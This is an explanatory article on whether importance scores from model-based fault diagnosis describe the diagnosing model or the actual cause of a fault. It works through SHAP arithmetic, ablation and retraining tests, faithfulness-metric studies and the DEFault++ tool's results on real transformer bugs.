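# Faithfulness of model-based fault explanations: what importance scores show about a diagnosing model and about the cause of a fault

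## What a fault explanation claims

Fault diagnosis uses measurements of a faulty system to find out what is wrong with it. The diagnosed system may be a factory machine, a computer program or a patient. A symptom is an observable effect of the fault, such as heat, noise, an error message or a fever. The root cause is the specific defect that produced the failure. Engineers now leave part of this work to a diagnosing model, which is trained to name a fault from measurements of the diagnosed system. Many diagnosing models come with importance scores, which rate how much each measurement counted towards the model's output.

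An importance score describes the model's calculation, but people can easily mistake it for a statement about the machine. If a model reports a fault and gives the vibration sensor the highest score, a mechanic may well start by looking for ways to stop the vibration. Whether the score also helps with the repair depends on facts about the machine that the score does not contain.

"Model-based" here refers to a trained diagnosing model, which learns about faults from examples. In the older field called model-based diagnosis, the "model" is an explicit description of how the system should work, written in logic or equations, and diagnosis means reasoning about where the system departs from it. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a circuit with two logic gates. One formula per gate specifies what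 it should output, and an output that contradicts the formulas means that at least one gate is faulty. According to Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a review of work in manufacturing, most early research took this approach. It needs an accurate mathematical model of the process and handles disturbances poorly if they are missing from that model. The diagnosis is stated in terms of components because the circuit description lists them and what each should do, whereas a trained classifier can be accurate without any such list.

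### A clogged nozzle

Maged and colleagues discuss a computer-controlled cutting machine whose monitoring system reports that the tool is overheating. An explanation of that alarm would point to the temperature reading, but the problem to fix might be the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle. A toy case adds one more link to this example. A clogged nozzle starves the tool head of coolant, the head overheats (symptom A), and the heat makes it vibrate (symptom B).

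Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on records of many runs, half of them with a clogged nozzle and half without. The head was hot and vibrating in every clogged run, and neither hot nor vibrating in the others. Either temperature or vibration alone would separate the two groups. The trained classifier happens to use only vibration. It outputs "clogged nozzle" when the head vibrates and "no fault" when it does not, and it is always right on these runs.

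A correct importance score for this classifier assigns all the importance to B and none to A. Anyone can check this by overwriting the classifier's input values. Changing the vibration value flips the output, but changing the temperature value has no effect.

The same score is useless as a repair instruction. If the mechanic bolts a damper onto the head, the vibration stops and the classifier reports no fault, but the nozzle stays clogged and the head stays hot. Cooling the head with a fan would help more because it removes both symptoms, yet temperature scored zero. Only clearing the nozzle removes the fault, and no division of credit between A and B could have identified the nozzle because it is not among the measurements.

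This mismatch occurs generally, in both directions. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal attribution score, points out that a measurement can be highly predictive because it stands in for a cause or is a downstream effect of one, and that an intervention can have a real effect while receiving little predictive importance.

### Three questions about one explanation

An explanation of a fault invites three questions, and each needs its own kind of test.

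- Is the diagnosis right? To answer, one compares the model's output with the true fault, which somebody must know from inspecting the system or from having put the fault there on purpose.
- Does the score describe the diagnosing model? This is internal faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the way the model reached its decision. One tests it by changing the model's inputs and watching the output.
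- Does the score name what produced the fault? That takes causal evidence, meaning evidence about the diagnosed system itself, usually from changing something in it.

For the vibration classifier, the answers are yes, yes and no. The diagnosis is right because vibration is a reliable sign of a clogged nozzle in these records, and the score is right because the classifier relies on vibration. The words "clogged nozzle" appear in the output because people used them to label the training runs. The score only records which sign the classifier used to choose between labels.

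An importance score can describe the classifier's reasoning accurately even when the diagnosis is wrong. If a loose mounting bolt made the head vibrate, the classifier would wrongly report a clogged nozzle, and the score would still show how it reached that answer. A correct diagnosis can also come with a poor account of what happened. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations in which agents built on language models looked for faults in microservices, applications made of many small programs that call one another. It compared the agents' accounts with manually validated paths showing how each fault spread. Agents that located the fault correctly had often failed to reconstruct its spread, particularly the links between affected services.

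An importance score that does not show what caused a fault can still be useful. Vibration, for example, led the mechanic to the right machine. Such a score is supporting evidence that makes a diagnosis worth investigating but does not establish the cause.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for computing importance scores, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the measurements, which this literature calls features, and the payoff is the model's output for one case.

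Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so the formula averages over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With no features known, the expected output is the base value, the model's average output. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the base value, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy both local accuracy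 and two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model increases its contribution. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its value minus its mean, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

The vibration classifier can be described with two features, temperature (A) and vibration (B). A is 1 for "hot", B is 1 for "vibrating", and the output is 1 for "clogged nozzle"; each is 0 otherwise. The output equals B. The run to be explained is faulty, with A = 1 and B = 1. Half of all runs are faulty, so the base value is 1/2. When B is known, the expected output is 1, whether or not A is known. Two rules give different values for $v(A)$, the expected output when only the temperature is known. The marginal rule draws the unknown vibration value from all runs, hot and cool alike, which gives 1/2.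 The conditional rule draws it only from runs with the known temperature. These are the hot runs, in which the head always vibrated, so the result is 1.

| | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only A known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only B known | 1 | 1 |
| A and B known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of A | ½ [(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0 | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼ |
| Score of B | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − ½)] = ½ | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼ |

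Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same arithmetic and prefer the marginal rule, because the conditional rule gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional rule and treated the marginal one as a convenient approximation. The two rules agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, and symptoms of a single fault are hardly ever independent.

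Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under the marginal rule but received credit under the conditional rule, because it correlates with features the model uses. For someone who wants to know how the model works, that credit is an error. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a cancer drug from the activity of 40 genes among 1,000. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. Spreading credit over correlated features can therefore give a better list of candidates to test, though the list alone does not distinguish the causal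 genes from those that merely correlate with them.

A score that takes the causal chain into account can still fail to show which variable comes first. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calculates such a score for a chain in which X produces M and M produces Y, with a model that predicts Y from M alone. Because setting X changes M, X now receives credit, and X and M score 0.25 each. The same calculation for the cutting machine would rank temperature and vibration equally, without showing that temperature comes earlier in the chain. Someone also has to supply the chain. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates this with salaries. Under the conditional rule, learning that a person has a degree changes the age one expects, although giving someone a degree does not change their age. Avoiding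 this error requires a causal model of how age, education and seniority affect one another, which the importance scores do not provide.

### Observing and intervening

All of this depends on the difference between observing that something is so and making it so. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ given that one observes $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability when someone intervenes to set $x$. In the cutting-machine records, the probability of a clogged nozzle given no vibration is zero. If the mechanic fits dampers to every machine so that none vibrates, the probability of a clogged nozzle stays at 1/2, because changing a variable affects only what lies downstream of it, even though observing it is informative about everything upstream.

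The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and whether a storm comes, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the dial by hand does not cause one. An intervention in the strict sense is a "surgical" change, one that affects other things only through the thing altered. Not every deliberate action qualifies. Patients given a drug may recover because of the placebo effect, even if the drug itself does nothing. Likewise, a mechanic who fits a damper and flushes the coolant line on the same visit will fix the machine without learning whether the damper helped.

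Pearl argues that observations alone cannot answer questions about interventions. They can help when combined with assumptions about what causes what, but the answer is then only as good as those assumptions. More records of hot, vibrating machines would not by themselves make the classifier a better guide to repair.

Chen and colleagues, like several other researchers, call marginal SHAP scores "interventional", a term that can mislead. Computing the scores does involve an intervention, but on the classifier's inputs, not on the machine. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true property from the number that enters the algorithm, and they stress that their causal claim does not concern features "in the real world outside the computer". Setting the vibration input to zero, for example, does not stop the machine vibrating, so it provides good evidence about what drives the diagnosing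 model but none about what drives the machine. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

### When the diagnosed system is an AI model

AI developers face the same problem, because they increasingly use models to diagnose faults that arise in training other models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT‑5.3‑Codex. *SIGMA* (2025), a system for training on new hardware, has three language-model agents search for machines with symptoms, meaning readings that differ from their neighbours' or from their own past readings. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, 2026) built DEFault++ to diagnose faults in transformers, the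 architecture behind most language models, because the visible symptom rarely identifies the faulty component. Disappointing results after fine-tuning, for instance, can come from a faulty attention mask, stale cache entries or wrong information about word positions.

Some training faults barely show. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and a range of other forecasting methods the first fifth of real training runs, and none could reliably predict which runs would fail. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 61 problems in the training of five models at Amazon. Of these, 32 were silent: the run continued without an error while its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, kept falling. In one case the software had loaded a set of weight matrices the wrong way round. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48,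 then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

Amazon's coding agent narrows down each failure with small tests, then reruns the failed job with one thing changed to confirm the cause or the fix. The rerun intervenes on the diagnosed system, and no importance score can replace it. But it takes time and computing power. Wen and colleagues cite figures from one production platform where diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average, which makes it tempting to stop at a ranked list of suspicious measurements.

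## Removing the top-ranked evidence

One way to check an importance score is to delete the evidence it ranks highest and measure how much worse the diagnosis gets. Jahan and colleagues ran this test, called group ablation, on DEFault++, which sorts its measurements of a training run into feature groups. Each root cause has a prototype, the average representation of its training examples, and DEFault++ picks the cause whose prototype is nearest to the run. The gap between the two nearest prototypes is the difference in their distances from the run, and a group's importance score is its share of the evidence favouring the nearest one.

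For each run, Jahan and colleagues zeroed out the two highest-scored groups and measured how far the gap fell, then did the same with two groups picked at random. Removing the top two shrank the gap more than removing a random pair in every fault category they evaluated, for both encoder models such as BERT and decoder models such as GPT-2. They call this "a model-consistency check, not causal attribution". In their view, it supports internal faithfulness but does not establish that the highlighted groups capture what went wrong in the training run.

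Their reason is that their benchmark, the collection of healthy and faulty training runs on which they trained and tested DEFault++, contains no independent record of which groups ought to score highly. They injected every fault themselves and know which component they altered, but a fault in one component disturbs measurements in others. For example, a transformer compares vectors called queries and keys to compute attention scores, which determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. Corrupting the projections, the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys, therefore changes the attention scores too, so the location of the fault does not establish which groups should contain the evidence. Jahan and colleagues suggest a further fault-injection study on the diagnosed system itself to test which groups change downstream of each fault.

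### What "zeroing out" could mean

How much the ablation could have revealed depends on what the researchers set to zero. The distance from a run to a prototype is a sum with one term per feature group, and the simplest procedure is to drop a group's term. Let $\Delta_g$ be the amount by which group $g$ favours the predicted root cause over the nearest alternative. The gap is the sum of these contributions, so removing a set $S$ of groups leaves

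$$\text{gap}_{\text{after}} = \sum_{g} \Delta_g - \sum_{g \in S} \Delta_g$$

The importance scores rank the groups with positive contributions by size and are zero for the rest. If at least two contributions are positive, the top two groups have the largest combined contribution of any pair, so removing a different pair cannot shrink the gap more.

Suppose a run has four groups and a gap of 8, where the top two groups contribute 8 in total and the other two contribute a net of zero. The four groups form six possible pairs to remove.

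| Pair removed | Number of pairs | Average gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Both top groups | 1 | 0 |
| One top group and one other | 4 | 4 |
| Both other groups | 1 | 8 |
| Any pair, at random | 6 | 4 |

Removing the top two groups reduces the gap from 8 to 0, while removing a random pair reduces it to 4 on average. These results can be calculated without running an experiment. With the 12 groups of the encoder version, removing a random pair reduces the gap by a sixth on average. Removing the top two reduces it by at least their share of the total importance score, so if they hold 60% of the score, the gap shrinks by at least 60%. The same would be true of an untrained network with random numbers for prototypes. This kind of ablation can therefore show how concentrated the evidence is, but it cannot show that the scores are wrong.

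This guarantee holds only if at least two groups have positive contributions and the alternative prototype stays the same throughout. If only one group has a positive contribution, all the others tie at a score of zero, and the runner-up may be a group that favours the alternative, so that removing it widens the gap. To see why the alternative must stay the same, suppose that in the four-group run a third root cause lies slightly farther off, at a gap of 9, and that the two groups that contribute nothing against the nearest alternative together contribute 10 against this one. Removing those two groups leaves a gap of −1, so the third root cause becomes the diagnosis. The gap to the nearest alternative has then fallen from 8 to −1, a drop of 9, while removing the top two groups lowers it by 8. Researchers who recalculate the nearest alternative after each removal could therefore get a negative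 result.

Another procedure is to set the run's internal representation of a group to zero and leave the prototypes alone. The group's contribution does not vanish then. The squared distance from zero to a prototype is the prototype's own squared length, so the contribution becomes

$$\Delta'_g = \|\tilde{\pi}_g\|^2 - \|\hat{\pi}_g\|^2$$

where $\hat{\pi}_g$ is the part of the predicted prototype that belongs to group $g$ and $\tilde{\pi}_g$ is the same part of the alternative. This number has nothing to do with the run under diagnosis. The top two groups keep an advantage because they start with the largest contributions, but they can lose.

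The most demanding procedure overwrites the measurements themselves and reruns the diagnosing model. It is the only one that tests whether the highlighted measurements drove the diagnosis. Its result can differ from the others because DEFault++ passes information between connected groups before it calculates any distance, so the representation labelled "attention score" also contains information from the projection measurements. If the important evidence came from the projection measurements, erasing the attention-score measurements might barely change the gap, even though that group ranked first.

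Jahan and colleagues write that they "zeroed out" the groups but do not specify which of these procedures they used. Unless they reran the model on altered measurements, the ablation is weak evidence even for internal faithfulness. It would also help to know how often the diagnosis changed, because a gap can shrink a good deal without reaching zero.

### Two classifiers that agree

In a second check, Jahan and colleagues tracked how often DEFault++'s two methods of identifying a root cause agreed on the root cause during training. The first method is the comparison with prototypes, and the second is a conventional classifier that scores each root cause in the fault category. Agreement rose steadily. The conventional classifier improved faster at first, but the prototypes had caught up by the middle of training. After training, the tool uses only the prototypes, because a distance, unlike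 the classifier's output, splits neatly into one part per feature group.

Continued disagreement between the two classifiers would have been a reason to distrust an explanation based on the prototypes. Their agreement is less informative because they are trained together on the same labels and share an encoder, the part of the network that turns measurements into internal representations. If the encoder has picked up a quirk of the benchmark, that quirk affects both classifiers. High accuracy also produces agreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of runs must both be right, and so agree, on at least 80% of them.

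Classifiers can agree on the diagnosis while relying on different evidence. On the records of the cutting machine with the clogged nozzle, a classifier that uses only temperature and one that uses only vibration would always give the same diagnosis, but a correct importance score for one would be wrong for the other.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test whose outcome was not settled in advance for most of the methods they compared. They used a detector that reports unusual sounds from machines such as fans, gearboxes and valves. For each of 14 types of machine, there were 1,000 training recordings, all of normal operation, and 200 test recordings. The detector turns a recording into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each frequency and moment, and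 its anomaly score reflects how far the recording is from the normal ones.

Buck and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the parts of a spectrogram. Occlusion masks small patches one at a time and records how the output changes. The other three use gradients, which show how the output would respond to tiny changes. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from silence to the recording, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the recording, and Grad-CAM uses them to weight the activity in one of the network's layers.

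The researchers divided the spectrum into five 1,600 Hz bands and set each band to zero in turn to find out what the detector relied on. The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen anomalous recording as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The development and evaluation sets contain different types of machine.

| Band removed | AUC, development set | AUC, evaluation set |
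|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1,600 Hz | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 76.8% | 69.0% |

Next they used a rank correlation to check whether the bands that a method scored highly were also the ones whose removal changed the anomaly score most. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Occlusion averaged 0.884, Grad-CAM 0.536, integrated gradients 0.530 and SmoothGrad 0.400. Results varied widely between machines, so a high correlation on one machine does not show that a method can be trusted on another. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.922 on a toy car but −0.253 on a toy train, where it tended to give higher scores to bands whose removal changed the anomaly score less.

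The gradient methods could fail this test because they calculate their scores without removing anything. Occlusion was more likely to do well because it masks parts of the spectrogram and measures how the output changes, which is nearly what the test does on a larger scale. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity partly explains its high correlation. The overlap is still less complete than in an ablation that drops terms from a sum, since the effects of masking small patches need not predict the effect of masking a whole band. On the toy drone, occlusion scored only 0.529, lower than Grad-CAM.

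A method can pass this test and still mislead an engineer. For valves, detection improved substantially when the researchers removed the band from 1,600 to 3,200 Hz, so information from that band had been misleading the detector. Their measure of reliance counts any change in the anomaly score, whether it helps or hurts detection. A faithful explanation should therefore give the band a high score if the detector relies on it, and an engineer who took that score as a clue to the valve's defect would repeat the detector's mistake.

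### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The output of a removal test alone does not show why it changed. A spectrogram with one band silenced, for example, is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the detector's output may change because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar.

The replacement value also matters. Some of DEFault++'s measurements record how strongly training updates each component. A raw zero there would mean that the component had stopped learning, and one of the benchmark's faults causes this by freezing the query, key and value projections. An ablation that replaced measurements with raw zeros could therefore add symptoms of a fault instead of removing evidence. DEFault++ rescales its measurements, so a zero written in after rescaling would probably stand for an average value, which is less misleading. But a real run might never produce average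 values in one group alongside extreme values in neighbouring groups.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to solve this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses an importance method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average value, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks retrained with 90% of the pixels replaced at random still classified about 64% of images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than a random ranking at finding the pixels whose loss reduced accuracy.

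However, retraining tests whether a network can do without the removed information, not whether the original network used it. In the cutting machine example, the classifier reads only vibration, so a correct score gives vibration all the credit. If an engineer deletes vibration from the records and trains a new classifier, it will learn to read temperature and make no mistakes. Accuracy does not fall, so vibration was unimportant by ROAR's standard. Deleting temperature gives the same result, so the test cannot distinguish the correct score from one that credits temperature alone. This is a serious problem for diagnosis because symptoms of a single fault often overlap in this way.

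The sound study combines elements of both approaches. Its AUC figures come from detectors that Buck and colleagues trained and tested with a band missing. Its correlations depend on how much the detector's output changes when a band is masked, but it is less clear whether the detector was retrained first. The general description of the framework includes retraining after each removal, while the detailed procedure compares the outputs for the original and masked spectrograms without mentioning retraining. If the detector was retrained, the correlations would partly measure what a detector can learn without the band. Otherwise they measure how one particular detector reacts to masking, and some of that reaction may occur because the masked input is unlike the data it was trained on.

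### Changing the model instead of the input

Researchers can avoid strange inputs by altering the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the importance scores at each stage. This destroys what a network has learned, so scores that describe its reasoning should change. Scores from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Guided backpropagation was mostly picking out edges in the picture, which look much the same whatever the network has learned.

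The check is good at detecting methods that ignore the model, but scores can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. Grad-CAM passed the check on photographs, yet its scores for the toy train contradicted the detector's behaviour. DEFault++ would very likely pass too, because it calculates its scores from distances that depend directly on the network's weights.

Altering a model also makes it possible to test the metrics used to judge explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examines metrics that rate how faithfully a language model's written explanation reflects its reasoning. Such metrics are hard to judge because nobody normally knows which explanation is faithful, so Zaman and Srivastava built cases in which they would know. For instance, they altered one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and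 another so that it treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should answer no, but "Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation only for the first.

A good metric should rate the faithful explanation in each pair above the unfaithful one. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced this measure in 2022 for importance scores, using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Zaman and Srivastava use chance level, 0.50, as the baseline. Their main experiments covered four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and they planted the false beliefs by stating them in the prompt. The table shows four of the metrics, with Qwen's result first.

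| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

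The metric most similar to group ablation is filler tokens, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes, on the assumption that replacing faithful reasoning will change it more. On fact-checking, it picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time with Qwen but only 28% of the time with Gemma, so a researcher who had validated it on one model would have been badly misled about the other. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that unfamiliar inputs distort a similar metric, which cuts the reasoning short. A sentence that breaks off halfway may change the model's prediction whether or not the explanation was faithful.

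Paraphrasing avoids broken text by rewording the reasoning, and the prediction should stay the same. It was the most consistent metric, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, though the difference was statistically significant in only five and never large. CC-SHAP uses SHAP scores to compare the words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Its values ranged from 0.318 to 0.939 on the analogy task alone.

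The zeros for counterfactual edits exaggerate the metric's weakness, because diagnosticity counts a tie between two explanations as a failure. The metric inserts a random word into the question and classifies an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. This yes-or-no result will often be the same for both explanations. Graded metrics avoid most ties. The filler-tokens metric, for example, scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen when it measured the size of the change, but only 0.008 in a yes-or-no version.

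These experiments also depend on whether the altered model acquired the false beliefs. Zaman and Srivastava measured whether it assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It did so nearly always on fact-checking but less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because the new facts conflicted with well-known ones. CC-SHAP's 0.939 on the analogy task is therefore hard to interpret, since the explanation it scored as more faithful may not have been the faithful one.

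The same approach could test group ablation. Researchers could train one version of DEFault++ without the attention-score measurements and another without the projection measurements, then keep the runs that both versions diagnose the same way. They would know that a score was wrong if it assigned importance to the missing measurements, and could check whether ablation rated it below a score that assigned importance only to measurements the model had received. Because DEFault++ passes information between groups, its own scores might well assign importance to the missing group.

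## Comparing explanations with real bug fixes

Group ablation tests an explanation against the model that produced it. Bug fixes are independent of the model, because programmers found and repaired the defects without help from DEFault++. In the trace-to-code check, Jahan and colleagues ran DEFault++ on real bugs and compared the measurements it highlighted in each training run with the code change that fixed the bug.

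They collected 20 reports of transformer bugs from open-source projects on GitHub and reproduced 11 of them. DEFault++ detected eight of the 11, assigned all eight to the correct fault category and identified the correct root cause for four. The table lists these eight bugs. "QKV" stands for the query, key and value projections, the weight matrices that prepare each token's representation for attention. The key-value (KV) cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

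| Bug | Category | Main evidence | What the fix corrected | Root cause right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jax#23349 | Masking | Attention to padding tokens | Attention to padding tokens | Yes |
| pytorch#103082 | Masking | Attention to future tokens | The mask that hides future tokens | Yes |
| ai-edge-torch#6 | QKV | Raw attention scores | How the projections' saved weights are loaded | Yes |
| diffusers#11903 | QKV | Size of updates to the projections | Which projections fine-tuning updates | Yes |
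| transformers#19045 | Positional | Sensitivity to token position | Distances between tokens | No |
| transformers#17886 | Positional | Similarity between attention heads | Use of token positions | No |
| nsa-pytorch#20 | KV cache | Cache behaviour | When the current token enters the cache | No |
| transformers#35896 | Variant | How evenly attention is spread | Which layers attend only to nearby tokens | No |

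Of the other three bugs, one crashed the program before DEFault++ could collect any measurements. Another involved the layout of data in memory, which the tool does not measure. The third appeared only when the model generated text, but DEFault++ takes its measurements during fine-tuning.

The detection figure covers only faulty versions of the code, so a tool that called every run faulty would score 100%. On the benchmark, where half the runs were healthy, 20% of DEFault++'s alarms for encoder models and 9% of those for decoder models were false. The category results are more impressive, because guessing among 11 or 12 categories would be right less than once in ten runs on average.

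The root causes are a different matter. Once the category is right, only a few candidates remain: three each for masking and positional faults, four for QKV faults, five for cache faults and two for variant faults, in which the model uses the wrong form of attention. Picking at random from the right list would produce, on average,

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 2.5$$

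correct root causes in these eight runs, and four or more about 22% of the time. Four out of eight is therefore weak evidence that DEFault++ can identify the root causes of real bugs, although eight runs are too few to show that it can't. On benchmark runs held back from training, it found the right root cause about 80% of the time.

The evidence looks as plausible for the four wrong root causes as for the four right ones. For nsa-pytorch#20, DEFault++ highlighted cache behaviour, and the bug was in the cache. But the tool diagnosed a failure to discard outdated entries, when the real problem was that the current token's entry arrived too late. Importance scores compare the chosen root cause with its nearest alternative, so if that alternative was the true cause, the highest-scoring group contributed most to the wrong diagnosis, even though it matches the code that the fix changed.

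### Fine-tuning that changes nothing

Jahan and colleagues use a short program to illustrate the bug diffusers#11903, which comes from Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. An attention layer normally applies three separate projections to its input. Fusing them into one layer saves time. On the image model Flux, sayakpaul, in *[Core] fuse_qkv_projection() to Flux*, measured 8.5 seconds with fused projections and 11.5 seconds without. In the buggy program, the fusing function copies the three weight matrices into a new layer, which the model uses from then on. The old projections stay in the model but no longer do anything.

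A developer then fine-tunes the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. The developer requests adapters on the query and value projections, and LoRA attaches them to the old modules with those names. Training finishes without an error or an invalid number, but the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as it did before. Inspecting the model's list of modules would not reveal the problem, because the old projections are still valid modules.

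DEFault++ flagged this run as faulty, chose the QKV category and gave the root cause as a stale projection update path. The strongest sign was that updates to the old projections were close to zero compared with those to the fused layer. Two feature groups together received 73% of the importance score: QKV alignment, which compares queries, keys and values, and optimisation, which covers gradients and weight updates. Both groups fit the repair, which makes LoRA update the projections the model actually uses.

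Two details make this result harder to interpret. First, in the paper's description of the diagnosing model, the distance calculation has no separate group for optimisation. Optimisation measurements belong to the groups of the components they describe, so it is unclear how optimisation could receive its own share. Second, Jahan and colleagues report that the loss fell normally, but adapters that do not affect the output cannot lower it. Their comparison with updates to the fused layer suggests that their reproduction trained that layer too. An ordinary LoRA run would keep that layer fixed, and the contrast that revealed the bug might then disappear.

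### One signature, two mechanisms

The benchmark contains a similar fault but not this one. The injected fault freezes the gradients of the query, key and value projections, so they stop updating while the model goes on using them. In the real bug, gradients still flowed, but to parameters that the model did not use. Jahan and colleagues note this difference and take the correct diagnosis as a sign that DEFault++ generalises beyond the faults it was trained on, because the two faults share a signature.

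Their description of the gradients is slightly inaccurate. Changing a parameter that the model does not use cannot affect the loss, so the parameter's gradient is zero or missing and the optimiser has nothing to apply. Both faults therefore produce near-zero updates, although they have different causes and need different repairs.

| | Injected fault | Real bug |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use these projections? | Yes | No |
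| Why do they not change? | Their updates are switched off | They have no effect on the loss |
| What happens if a developer switches updates on? | The projections start to learn | The output stays the same |
| What repairs the fault? | Switching updates on | Attaching LoRA to the layer in use |

Generalisation of this kind is useful for raising an alarm, but it also means that one explanation fits two mechanisms. A developer who took "the projections are not updating" to be the cause, and switched their updates on, would fix the injected fault but not the real bug. The developer can distinguish the two mechanisms by overwriting the old projections with zeros and running the diagnosed model again. The output will change only if the model still uses them.

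Near-zero updates can also be harmless. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed on purpose, so a healthy LoRA run may show them too, depending on whether the measurement includes the adapters. The benchmark's healthy runs differ in things like random seed, data order and training settings, and may include no examples of deliberately frozen projections for DEFault++ to learn from.

The root-cause labels are too broad to show differences of this kind. DEFault++ has four labels for QKV faults: parameter initialisation, head interaction, dynamic parameter registration and dimension. In ai-edge-torch#6, the code that loads a saved model assigned the projection weights incorrectly. None of the four labels mentions loading, but the diagnosis still counts as correct. QKV root causes were the hardest to identify on the benchmark. Averaged over the root causes, DEFault++ found 69% of them in encoder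 models and 59% in decoder models. Jahan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to several of these root causes disturbing the same measurements.

### What counts as a match

A match between an explanation and a bug fix is some evidence that the explanation identifies the cause of the fault. The programmers who wrote the fixes were not trying to agree with DEFault++, and the tool had learned only from injected faults in small text models. It could have highlighted the embeddings for a masking bug, which would not have matched a fix to the mask. The two masking bugs are the most convincing cases. Attention leaked to padding tokens in one and to future tokens in the other, and DEFault++ reported the right leak each time. The measured leak returned to zero in both fixed versions, which is stronger evidence than the match because it comes from changing the diagnosed system.

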